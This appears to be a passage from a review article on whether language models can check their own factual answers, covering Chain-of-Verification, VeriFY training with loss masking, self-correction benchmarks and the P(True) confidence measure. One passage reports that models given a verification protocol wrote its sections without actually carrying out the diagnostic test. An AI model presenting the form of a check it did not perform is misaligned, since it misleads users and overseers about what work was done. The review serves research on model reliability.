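Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) report in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning can do this. They tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so any difference comes from how the model uses them. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection from SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions follow simple templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

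Their main measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that is right in 2% of its attempts has about an 87% chance of giving the right answer at least once in 100 attempts. If it is right once in 10,000 attempts, that chance is about 1%. A difference at high k, with many attempts, therefore suggests that reasoning lets the model reach answers it would otherwise almost never give, rather than just favouring answers that were already likely.

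Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the advantage often grew as k increased towards 100. With Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of k. Reasoning probably didn't help by breaking hard questions into easier steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and the gains were no larger on the questions labelled as complex, though there were few of these.

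Gekhman and colleagues then tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. On SimpleQA-Verified, the model's single-attempt accuracy was 0.206 with no reasoning and 0.262 with the filler. On EntityQuestions, it was 0.457 with no reasoning and 0.554 with the filler. A single "Let me think." helped less, so some of the gain came from the extra computing time and not just from being in reasoning mode.

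With its real reasoning, the model scored about 0.279 and 0.569 on slightly smaller versions of the two sets. Meaningless filler therefore produced most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy, although real reasoning was still clearly better when the model had many attempts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined. Studies of earlier models had found no benefit from filler, so the effect may depend on training for reasoning.

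One question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, the model answered 2019. With reasoning, it correctly answered 2018, although its text only restated the question and planned a web search that it could not carry out. It also answered 2018 with the repeated filler, but not with the single sentence. Reading the reasoning would not explain the correction, because nothing written there produced it. A self-check could improve accuracy in the same way, even if its content had no effect on the answer.

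A second experiment showed that the content of the reasoning also matters. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, and removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer. With reasoning switched off, the model did considerably better when given the remaining facts than when given a meaningless list of similar length. When the facts were instead used in place of the reasoning text, the model matched its full reasoning performance on EntityQuestions with far less text.

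When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model first answered Jitari Malla. While reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the right answer, Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. With reasoning off, the model also answered correctly when given the list without the tenth king, but it named the seventh king when given filler of the same length. The related facts had made the missing one easier to recall. A verification question about a director's first feature could work the same way, by bringing up facts that the draft had not used.

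The model has to recall the related facts correctly, however. The researchers collected 100 reasoning texts per question and used a model with web search to verify each fact in them. They compared texts in which every fact was right with texts that contained at least one false fact:

| Questions | Right final answers, all facts true | Right final answers, a false fact present |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
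| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, which would exaggerate this difference. The researchers therefore also compared reasoning texts for the same question, and the ones with false facts still led to fewer right answers. This is a correlation, since nobody inserted false facts to test their effect, and the same gap in a model's knowledge could cause both the false facts and the wrong answers. But it gives a reason not to trust a check merely because it is detailed, since a check that recalls false facts is less useful than one that recalls nothing.

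Preferring reasoning texts whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. A self-check could not achieve this by itself, because the facts were checked using a web search.

Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, add modest support by training models to recall linking facts. They rewarded a small Qwen model for writing short statements that helped an unchanged copy of the model answer correctly. Without any retrieved text, the copy's accuracy on questions that require combining several facts rose from 24.2% to 30.0%. Because the copy itself was not trained, the statements must have caused the improvement. But the trained model had seen about 14,000 questions, and may have become better at choosing which facts to combine as well as at recalling them. Most of the other tests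 supplied retrieved text, which makes them weaker evidence about a model's own knowledge.

These experiments show that a second, better prepared recall can retrieve a fact that the first one missed, but none required a model to find a mistake in its draft. A self-check also has to replace the first answer when, and only when, the second is right.

### Errors that survive every recall

Repeated recall cannot correct a false belief, and may make it look more certain. Suppose a model gives the right name in 30% of its attempts and one particular wrong name in 60%. Two independent attempts will both give the wrong name with probability 0.36 and both give the right name with probability 0.09. The odds favouring the wrong name over the right one are therefore two to one after a single attempt, four to one after two matching attempts, and 2ⁿ to one after n matching attempts. The objection from shared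 weights applies fully here, because each new attempt draws on the same probabilities that caused the error.

A false claim that a model has learned can still conflict with something else it has learned. For example, a model may have learned both that people use only a tenth of their brains and that damage to almost any part of the brain has effects. A verification question could expose this conflict, but not if it only asks again what share of the brain people use.

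For a fact that the model never learned, such as Adam Kalai's birthday, abstaining remains the best outcome.

Calderon and colleagues count false beliefs and missing facts together, because a model fails the encoding test in either case. Their results therefore give only an upper limit on how many of the tested facts a model had learned wrongly. For the strongest models, that limit is a few per cent of the Wikipedia facts tested. It could be much higher for topics where the training text often repeats a mistake.

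### What happened when models revised their answers

Early experiments on self-correction mostly went badly. Huang and colleagues asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, with no outside help. They used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA), and questions that require combining facts (HotpotQA).

| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
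|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, combining facts | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

GPT-4 answered only 200 questions each in mathematics and common sense and 100 from HotpotQA, so its smaller changes may be due to chance, unlike GPT-3.5's fall on common sense. Huang and colleagues attribute that fall to the wrong options, which often looked relevant, and to the request for a review, which may have nudged the model towards changing its answer.

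Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains arose because the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. But a model that guessed again whenever it was wrong would also improve, so the gain is weak evidence that the model can judge its own answers.

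A survey by Kamoi and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the survey found no earlier work showing that a prompted model could correct itself using its own feedback, except on tasks unusually suited to self-correction.

Accuracy figures alone conceal what a review did. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) separates the share of wrong answers that a revision fixes from the share of right answers that it breaks. Writing c for the first and b for the second, and a for the accuracy of the drafts, gives

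accuracy after revision = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

Revision improves accuracy only if c/b is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the initial accuracy, c is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b is the share of right answers that it breaks. GPT-4's initial accuracy in mathematics was 95.5%, so c would have had to be more than about 21 times b. Breaking one right answer in 20 would have lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, more than the 4.5 points gained by fixing every wrong answer. A strong model can therefore lose accuracy through self-correction even if it fixes most of its mistakes.

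Strong models may also correct a smaller share of their own errors than weaker models do, according to a study by Li (2026) cited in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026). This seems at odds with the finding that strong models' errors are mostly failures to recall facts they hold, since such errors should be easier to fix. One possible explanation is that a strong model already recalls the easy facts in its draft, so the errors that remain are harder to fix with a second attempt.

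Newer models can gain accuracy by reviewing their answers, even though they also change many right answers to wrong ones. *SIRIS* (2026), which tests judgement more than factual recall, asked 13 models to judge when errors in a computer simulation undermine a recommendation, and then had them review their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, which raised its judgement score by 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, for a gain of one point.

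### Missing one's own mistakes

A model may hold the relevant fact, be able to recall it, and still never question its draft. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, isolated this failure by placing the same error in two positions. In one condition the user states that 1 + 1 = 3, and in the other the sentence appears as the beginning of the model's own answer. A model that corrects the user but continues happily after its own supposed mistake cannot be short of knowledge. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

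blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models not trained for reasoning, so placing the error in the model's own answer removed nearly two thirds of the right answers. The problems ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy, for example, rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost the same as its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. The models could already correct such errors, but nothing in the text had prompted them to do so.

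Tsui attributes the blind spot largely to training examples, which seldom show anyone making a mistake and correcting it. In most of the ordinary training sets, the typical answer contained no words such as "wait" or "however". Typical examples in two large sets of reasoning text contained 30 and 170 such words. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning text reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did better after their own errors than after the user's.

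The 64.5% figure does not measure how many everyday errors a model could catch, because Tsui inserted most of the errors, and a model may find an inserted mistake easier to reject than one it would make itself. When Tsui showed models their own natural errors as if they had come from a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A self-check could certainly have found the errors they caught. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or may again have failed to use it.

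A later experiment varied the label on the error more finely. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, put a false claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other runs they also repeated the claim, character for character, as a message from the user, the output of a tool or an entry in the system's memory. They counted how often the model explicitly rejected the claim:

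| Model, on mathematics | Claim only in its own reasoning | Claim repeated as a memory entry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.3% | 93.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning) | 76.7% | 93.4% |

Each percentage is based on only 30 cases, and the increase for gpt-oss-20B could be chance. Repeating the claim also draws attention to it, however it is labelled. Chen and colleagues examined this in one model and found that setting the claim apart and labelling it as external each contributed to the effect. The experiment used models from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect in the newest models is uncertain.

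The models often reached the right answer without rejecting the false claim in their text. Relabelling therefore increased visible corrections more than it improved accuracy. A written self-check can also mislead in this way, since it may leave an error uncorrected that the final answer avoids.

Both experiments suggest hiding the draft from the model, or presenting it as someone else's, and Chain-of-Verification includes a version that answers its verification questions without sight of the draft. This can remove a model's attachment to its answer, but it cannot supply facts that the weights lack. What a self-check can do for a single answer depends on how the weights hold the fact:

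| State of the fact | Example | What a self-check can do |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded and recalled | Sidney Lumet directed "12 Angry Men" | Confirm the draft, or wrongly replace it |
| Encoded but missed | Truman, when the draft is Eisenhower | Recover the fact through a new question, related facts or more computing time |
| Wrongly encoded | People use a tenth of their brains | Usually approve the error, unless another recalled fact contradicts it |
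| Never encoded | Adam Kalai's birthday | Lead the model to abstain, but not supply the answer |

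## Written checks before the final answer

A model may recall a fact it missed if the text contains a cue for it, and the model can write that cue itself. Chain-of-Verification (2023) gets existing models to write such cues through prompts alone. VeriFY (February 2026) trains a model to write a check before it answers a factual question.

### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, took one model through four steps:

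1. Draft: the model answers the question as usual.
2. Plan: the model reads the question and its draft, and writes verification questions about the draft's claims.
3. Answer: the model answers the verification questions from its own knowledge, without a search engine.
4. Revise: the model reads the draft, the verification questions and their answers, and writes a final answer.

In the paper's example, a user asks for politicians born in New York. The model's draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The model then asks where each was born, and answers Chicago, Queens and Boston. It keeps Trump in the final list and drops the other two.

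The method has four versions, which differ mainly in what the model can see when it answers the verification questions:

- Joint: the model writes the verification questions and answers together, with the draft in view.
- Two-step: a separate prompt contains the verification questions but not the draft.
- Factored: each verification question gets its own prompt, so the model sees neither the draft nor its other answers.
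- Factor and revise: the model answers as in the factored version, and a further prompt for each question then asks whether the answer agrees with the draft.

The joint version answers each verification question with the draft in its context, while the factored version answers from the question alone. Models tend to repeat what is already in their context, so if the draft implies that Clinton was born in New York, the joint version may repeat that birthplace and the error then passes the check. Kumaran and colleagues found a related effect, in which Gemma became more confident in its earlier answer about a latitude just because that answer was visible.

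Hiding the draft while the model answers verification questions doesn't make its later comparison of the answers with the draft reliable. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate the cross-check with a draft that mentions the American annexation of Texas in 1845. When asked in a verification question when Texas seceded from Mexico, the model answers 1836. They treat this as an inconsistency, but both dates are right because Texas was independent for nine years, so a model that followed this example would delete a true statement.

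### Results with an early Llama model

The experiments used Llama 65B, which Meta had released earlier in 2023. It had no training in following instructions, so the prompts included worked examples of each step. The first set had 56 questions built from the Wikidata database, such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" The second had 55 harder list questions from Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. The third had 418 questions from MultiSpanQA that each need several short answers, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year. In the last task, the model wrote biographies, and another model used retrieved documents to judge how many of the stated facts had support.

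| Task and measure | Draft only | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor and revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata lists, precision | 17% | 29% | 36% | 32% | not tested |
| Wikipedia categories, precision | 12% | 15% | 21% | 22% | not tested |
| MultiSpanQA, F1 | 39% | 46% | not tested | 48% | not tested |
| Biographies, supported facts | 55.9% | 60.8% | not tested | 63.7% | 71.4% |

F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. For MultiSpanQA, recall is the share of the reference answers that the model gave.

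On the Wikidata lists, the two-step version reduced the average number of wrong names per question from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also reduced the number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of more than a third. The biographies lost a much smaller share of their supported facts. Multiplying the average number of facts by the supported share gives about 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported facts in a draft biography, compared with 8.8 and 3.5 after the factor-and-revise version. On MultiSpanQA, recall rose from 38% to 46%, so the model added right answers as well as removing wrong ones.

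Every version that hid the draft did better than the joint version. In the biographies, hiding the draft added 2.9 percentage points, but an explicit instruction to cross-check added another 7.7. Each set of lists had only about 55 questions, so differences of a few points on those sets could be chance.

The form of the verification question also seemed to matter. On the Wikipedia categories, the factored version reached 22% precision with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether it was true or false. Such a question shows the model the draft's claim again, which partly undoes the benefit of hiding the draft.

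About 17% of the names in Llama's Wikidata lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. The list questions asked for people born in a given city, while the verification questions asked where a given person was born, which is the order a biography follows. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 also recalled more facts when a question ran in the same direction as the source article. A self-check may therefore work best when the original question runs in the harder direction. If the user asks where Hillary Clinton was born, the question already runs in the easier direction, so the model has no easier question to use as a check.

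### The same steps on newer models

Llama 65B is far weaker than current models. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested Chain-of-Verification with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B on more than 500 questions about chemicals and crystals, many of them obscure. The paper measured the share of the answers the models gave that were wrong.

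The check lowered the error rate on molecular formulas only slightly, from 21.7% to 18.8%. On space groups, which classify crystals by symmetry, the rate went from 5.8% to 6.0%. The models also got no better at predicting formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. A simpler request to critique and revise the answer raised the error rate on formation energy from 31% to 38%. The models corrected 35 wrong answers but changed 55 right ones to wrong ones.

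Missing knowledge probably explains much of this. Before any check, the error rate on formulas was 0% for well-known compounds and 58% for recent ones. Polat and colleagues also built a program that compared answers with chemical databases and gave the model the right value for each error it found. The models then corrected 80–97% of the flagged errors, whereas their own verification questions seldom produced the right value.

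Formation energy fits this explanation less well. Selecting the best of eight attempts cut its error rate from 31% to 21%, so the models could produce some correct values that Chain-of-Verification did not elicit. For these facts, the four steps may have been a poor way to prompt recall.

A detailed prompt can also lead a model to write the sections of a check without doing the check. In *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*, Yin (2026) gave four Qwen models a seven-step verification protocol. All 60 responses contained at least one section the protocol asked for, on predictions or on the limits of the conclusion. But the models carried out a diagnostic test in only one response, the same number as without the protocol. The experiment covered only three tasks, all about flawed reports.

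### Training a model to check itself

Altinisik and colleagues try to make checking a habit through training. VeriFY is the method behind the Peanuts example, and its training examples are called verification traces. Each trace has six stages:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. A verification question probes the draft.
3. The model answers the verification question without seeing the draft.
4. The model answers the original question again, this time with the verification question and its answer in view.
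5. A verdict states whether the second answer agrees with the draft.
6. The trace ends with the draft's answer if the two agree, and with an abstention if they do not.

In the Peanuts trace, both later answers name Truman instead of Eisenhower, so the verdict is "inconsistent" and the model abstains. In another trace, the draft and the second answer both name the Chicago Bears as winners of Super Bowl XX, and the model gives that answer.

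VeriFY can withhold a draft answer but, unlike Chain-of-Verification, never replaces it with a better one. For example, it can withhold "Eisenhower", but it doesn't give the user "Truman" even after the model has recalled that answer. This avoids the main danger of revision, which is that it can turn right answers into wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B gets 77% of TriviaQA questions right without a check. By the formula given earlier, revision would improve its accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it fixed were more than 3.3 times the share of right answers it broke.

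Altinisik and colleagues built the traces from the 87,622 training questions of TriviaQA. The model they meant to train wrote all the answers, and a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the verification questions and the verdicts. They kept a trace only if the verdict was "consistent" for a correct draft or "inconsistent" for a wrong one.

After training, the model writes the whole trace by itself as one continuous text, so the draft is in its context when it writes the later answers, as in the joint version of Chain-of-Verification. The later answers in its training data came from prompts that left out the draft. The model therefore has to imitate answers written independently of the draft, even though it can now see the draft and could copy from it.

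Altinisik and colleagues tried nine types of verification question. The table shows six of them for the capital of Canada when the draft is Toronto, with the F1 that two models reached on TriviaQA after training on that type alone:

| Type | Verification question | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Which Canadian city is the seat of the national government? | 81.2 | 91.2 |
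| Comparison | If Toronto is the capital because it is the largest city, is New York the capital of the United States? | 80.3 | 90.6 |
| History | When and why did Canada choose Toronto as its capital? | 79.9 | 90.2 |
| Reversal | Toronto is the capital of which country? | 79.5 | 89.9 |
| Source | Which official source would confirm that Toronto is the capital? | 78.7 | 90.0 |
| Justification | Why do you say that Toronto is the capital? | 78.3 | 90.3 |

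Every question in the table except the first repeats the draft's claim, which makes the answer less independent of the draft. Rewording the question scored best for both models. For Gemma-2-9B, rewording alone matched the best score of the full method, which mixes four types of question. A reworded question brings in no related facts, so the benefit seems to come mostly from testing whether the model's answer is stable. This is a narrower check than recalling a director's first feature, as in the film example.

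### Keeping false drafts out of the training

Training on a text normally raises the probability of every token in it. A trace that ends in abstention begins with a wrong draft, so ordinary training on the Peanuts trace would make the model more likely to answer "Eisenhower", the error the trace is supposed to catch.

Altinisik and colleagues prevent this by masking the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Each token normally adds −log p to the loss, where p is the probability that the model gave the token. Minimal masking leaves out every stage that contains a false answer:

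L = − Σ_{j: Hⱼ = 0} Σ_{t ∈ sⱼ} log p(t | x, s₁ … sⱼ₋₁, u)

Here x is the question, sⱼ is stage j of the trace, t is a token in that stage, and u is the part of the stage before t. Hⱼ is 1 if the stage contains a false answer and 0 otherwise. Reference answers determine H for the draft and the second answer, and two larger models judge the answer to the verification question.

Suppose the model gives its draft answer, "Eisenhower", a probability of 0.6. Without masking, that token adds −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, to the loss, and training reduces the loss by making "Eisenhower" more likely. Masking removes the token from the loss but leaves it in the text the model reads, so the model can still learn to write "inconsistent" when "Truman" follows "Eisenhower".

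A stricter form, span masking, leaves out everything up to and including the last false stage. In the Peanuts trace only the draft is false, so both forms mask the same text. If the second answer were false too, the model would learn only from the verdict and the abstention under span masking.

Masking removes the direct pressure to repeat a false draft, but the results do not show that this pressure made models state more falsehoods. In five of the eight models, training without masking led to fewer wrong answers than either form of masking. The unmasked and masked versions of each model scored within 0.4 percentage points of each other on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

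Masking mostly reduced needless abstention, which fell from 8.0% to 4.5% of questions for Gemma-2-9B with span masking. Unmasked training may have taught the model to write wrong drafts and then reject them, which would make it abstain on questions whose answers it knew. The published scores count only final responses, so they cannot confirm this.

### Weighing errors against abstentions

Altinisik and colleagues compare VeriFY with two other ways of getting a model to abstain. In knowledge probing, developers replace the model's wrong answers with a refusal such as "I don't know" and train it on the result. The model then has to decide from the question alone, without a written check, whether to answer. Self-consistency requires no training. The model answers several times and abstains if fewer than half of the repeats support its first answer.

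These are the results for Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Needless abstentions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0% | 77.8% | 100% | 87.5 |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 13.4% | 90.3% | 82.8% | 86.4 |
| Self-consistency | 74.0% | 11.3% | 4.4% | 86.7% | 94.3% | 90.4 |
| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5% | 6.6% | 8.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 90.6 |
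| VeriFY, minimal masking | 74.3% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 88.4% | 93.9% | 91.1 |
| VeriFY, span masking | 74.7% | 10.0% | 4.5% | 88.2% | 94.3% | 91.2 |

For span masking, the calculation is

precision = 74.7 / (74.7 + 10.0) = 88.2%

recall = 74.7 / (74.7 + 4.5) = 94.3%

F1 = 2 × 0.882 × 0.943 / (0.882 + 0.943) = 91.2%, using the unrounded values

VeriFY cuts wrong answers by more than half and lowers correct answers by only 2.3 points. Its F1 is less than one point higher than self-consistency's, but it needs only one longer response, while self-consistency needs several complete answers. An appendix to the paper reports slightly different figures for span masking, with 4.7% needless abstentions and an F1 of 91.1, so differences of a tenth of a point between versions mean little.

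F1 can also be written in terms of the counts themselves:

F1 = 2 × right / (2 × right + wrong + needless abstentions)

The F1 formula treats a wrong answer and a needless abstention as equally bad. It gives the original model a score of 87.5, because that model's own answers define what counts as known, so none of its abstentions can count as needless. Altinisik and colleagues leave this score out of their comparison. Compared with the original model, VeriFY raises F1 by 3.7 points and knowledge probing lowers it, even though knowledge probing cuts wrong answers by more than two thirds.

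A user who would rather get no answer than a wrong one would rank the methods differently. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that gives one point for a right answer and subtracts L points for a wrong one. With L = 1, span masking scores 64.7 points per 100 questions, unmasked VeriFY 63.9, self-consistency 62.7 and knowledge probing 57.4. With L = 3, unmasked VeriFY leads with 50.7, followed by span masking at 44.7, knowledge probing at 43.6 and self-consistency at 40.1. For this model, knowledge probing scores lower than unmasked VeriFY on TriviaQA whatever the value of L, because it gives fewer right answers and slightly more wrong ones.

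VeriFY's advantage over self-consistency was much larger for some small models. Qwen2.5-3B reached an F1 of 82.0 with VeriFY's minimal masking but only 41.2 with self-consistency, because self-consistency made it needlessly withhold 40.6% of all answers. The model often failed to judge correctly whether its own repeated answers agreed, so a better judge might have closed much of the gap.

### Questions from other sources

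A model could learn which kinds of TriviaQA question it tends to miss without learning to check anything. Altinisik and colleagues therefore tested the trained models on three other sets: HotpotQA, NQ-Open, which contains questions that people typed into a search engine, and FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. For Gemma-2-9B, F1 was as follows, with the original model's scores worked out in the same way as before:

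| Method | HotpotQA | NQ-Open | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.3 | 69.7 | 66.7 |
| Knowledge probing | 51.3 | 64.9 | 64.1 |
| Self-consistency | 65.6 | 71.8 | 68.4 |
| VeriFY, minimal masking | 66.1 | 73.9 | 69.9 |
| VeriFY, span masking | 65.3 | 73.2 | 67.5 |

VeriFY still helps on unfamiliar datasets, which is some evidence that the model learned more than the quirks of TriviaQA. The gains over the original model are between one and five points, and self-consistency beats span masking on two of the three datasets. Many errors remain. Span masking raises precision on HotpotQA from 44.2% to 54.3%, so nearly half of the answers the model gives are still wrong.

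Knowledge probing led the model to abstain very often on these sets. On HotpotQA, it answered only about 24% of the questions and withheld more than half of the answers it had known, but 64.9% of the answers it gave were correct. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, knowledge probing would score 7.2 per 100 questions, compared with 4.9 for span masking and 10.0 for unmasked VeriFY.

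### What the model may have learned

The larger model that wrote the verification questions and verdicts also had the correct answers. It was instructed not to put hints into the questions, but the example question in its instructions, about which city "houses the Parliament buildings", contains a clue that is missing from the original question about Canada's capital. Some training questions may therefore have been more revealing than any the smaller model can write for itself. The final scores come from the trained model working alone, so any such hints affected its training data but did not directly inflate its scores.

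The filter removed every trace in which a wrong draft agreed with the second answer, as happens when a model holds a stable false belief. It also removed every trace in which a right draft conflicted with the second answer. In the remaining traces, the draft is right exactly when the two answers agree. A model can learn from these traces to trust agreement, but they include no example in which the agreed answer is wrong.

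The filter also makes a shortcut possible. Because the verdict in training always matched the draft's correctness, the model could learn to detect its own uncertainty early, write a second answer that conflicts with the draft, and then abstain. That early signal of uncertainty would cause both the written comparison and the abstention.

Gemma-2-9B abstained on 15.3% of TriviaQA questions after training on its own traces with span masking, but on only 1.5% after training on traces from Qwen2.5-7B. Training on Qwen's traces raised its precision only slightly, from 77.8% to 79.9%. This may mean that the model had not learned a general skill of comparing two written answers, because the source of the traces should then matter less. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that each model family represents uncertainty in its own way, so one family's traces do not match another's signals.

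Differences between model families can't fully explain why training on another model's traces fails. Gemma-2-2B abstained on only 4.3% of questions after training on traces from Gemma-2-9B, compared with 24.9% after training on its own. Training Gemma-2-9B on traces from Gemma-2-2B did work. Another, simpler possible reason is that the traces show the other model rejecting drafts on questions it lacked the knowledge to answer, and the model being trained may have different knowledge.

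The reported experiments do not establish whether the written trace causes the abstention. Altinisik and colleagues varied the type and number of verification questions, the masking and the source of the traces. They also inserted an unrelated question and answer into the prompts of models without VeriFY training to test whether a mere disturbance would work as well, but F1 stayed below VeriFY's. They did not test the use condition, which requires changing the second answer or the verdict inside a finished trace and observing whether the model still abstains.

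The closest substitute is the comparison with knowledge probing. Both methods train the model to refuse questions that it had got wrong. On TriviaQA, unmasked VeriFY produced more right answers than knowledge probing for all eight models, but also more wrong answers for five of them. Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-4B gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so something about training with traces helped those two models. It could have been the comparison of answers, the extra computing time that Gekhman and colleagues found useful even with meaningless filler, or the removal of confusing training examples.

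### Use in Fanar 2.0

At least one released model has had this kind of training. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes an Arabic-centred AI platform from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, where VeriFY also originated. The platform's main language model, Fanar-27B, is built on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The first generation of Fanar used only knowledge probing, and the second adds self-verification traces with masked loss.

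The developers of Fanar 2.0 also refined knowledge probing. If an earlier version of the model got a question entirely wrong, they trained the model to abstain. If the answer was only partly wrong, they rewrote it to include a caution and a pointer to reliable sources. This suits longer answers better than a choice between answering with full confidence and abstaining.

On the hallucination part of a safety test, Fanar-27B scored 59.48, compared with 58.32 for Google's instruction-trained version of Gemma 3 27B and 72.06 for the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Abbas and colleagues do not break the score down by method. Fanar-27B was also trained on about 120 billion more tokens of pretraining data and nearly four million examples of instructions and responses, so its small lead over Gemma is almost no evidence about the effect of self-verification. Fanar 2.0 shows that developers can include the method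 in a full training process, but the method's effect at that scale is still unknown.

### Learning to judge solutions in mathematics

VeriFY has the model imitate written traces. Another approach is to reward correct verdicts and let the model work out how to reach them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics with three small Qwen2.5 models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They rewarded one copy of each model for solving problems and a second copy only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. Each training batch for the second copy had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so the model could not succeed by always approving.

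| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens per problem, trained to solve | Tokens per problem, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Averaged over six sets of problems, the models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and wrote less text. Alternating between the two kinds of training did better than training to solve alone, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Training to solve helped the smallest model only a little, so the first result is less striking than it looks. With that model's most common answer to each MATH500 problem taken as final, its accuracy was 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge.

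Training the models to solve problems did not reliably make them better at judging another model's solutions. The smallest model's judging accuracy stayed at about 46% after training to solve, but rose to 62.3% after training to judge. The middle model became a worse judge after training to solve. The largest improved by similar amounts with either kind of training, from 64.5% to 68.8% or 69.5%, so the difference between the two kinds may shrink in stronger models.

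Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models could recover from mistakes in their reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 insert errors into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue. The models trained to judge reached the right answer more often than those trained to solve. This supports the idea that models can learn to notice errors and act on them, at least in text they are continuing.

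The results may not carry over to factual recall. A model can check a calculation by working through it again, because every step follows from the problem and general rules, but it cannot work out a fact like Adam Kalai's birthday that way. Rewarding correct verdicts also trains a model only to tell right answers from wrong ones, since the reward depends on whether the verdict is right, not on whether the written reasons for it are true.

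## Confidence and agreement between samples as checks

Some checks produce only a number. Researchers usually get it from the probability the model gives to the word "True", from the agreement among repeated answers, or by asking the model to state its confidence.

### The probability of "True"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave a model a question, an answer it had produced, and two options, "True" and "False". They measured the probability the model assigned to "True", which they called P(True).

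Before a model outputs a token, it computes a raw score for every token it could choose. Write ℓT for the score of "True" and ℓF for the score of "False". In the version that Phalod uses,

P(True) = σ(ℓT − ℓF) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓT − ℓF))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. P(True) is 0.5 when the scores for "True" and "False" are equal, about 0.88 when the score for "True" is higher by 2, and about 0.12 when it is lower by 2.

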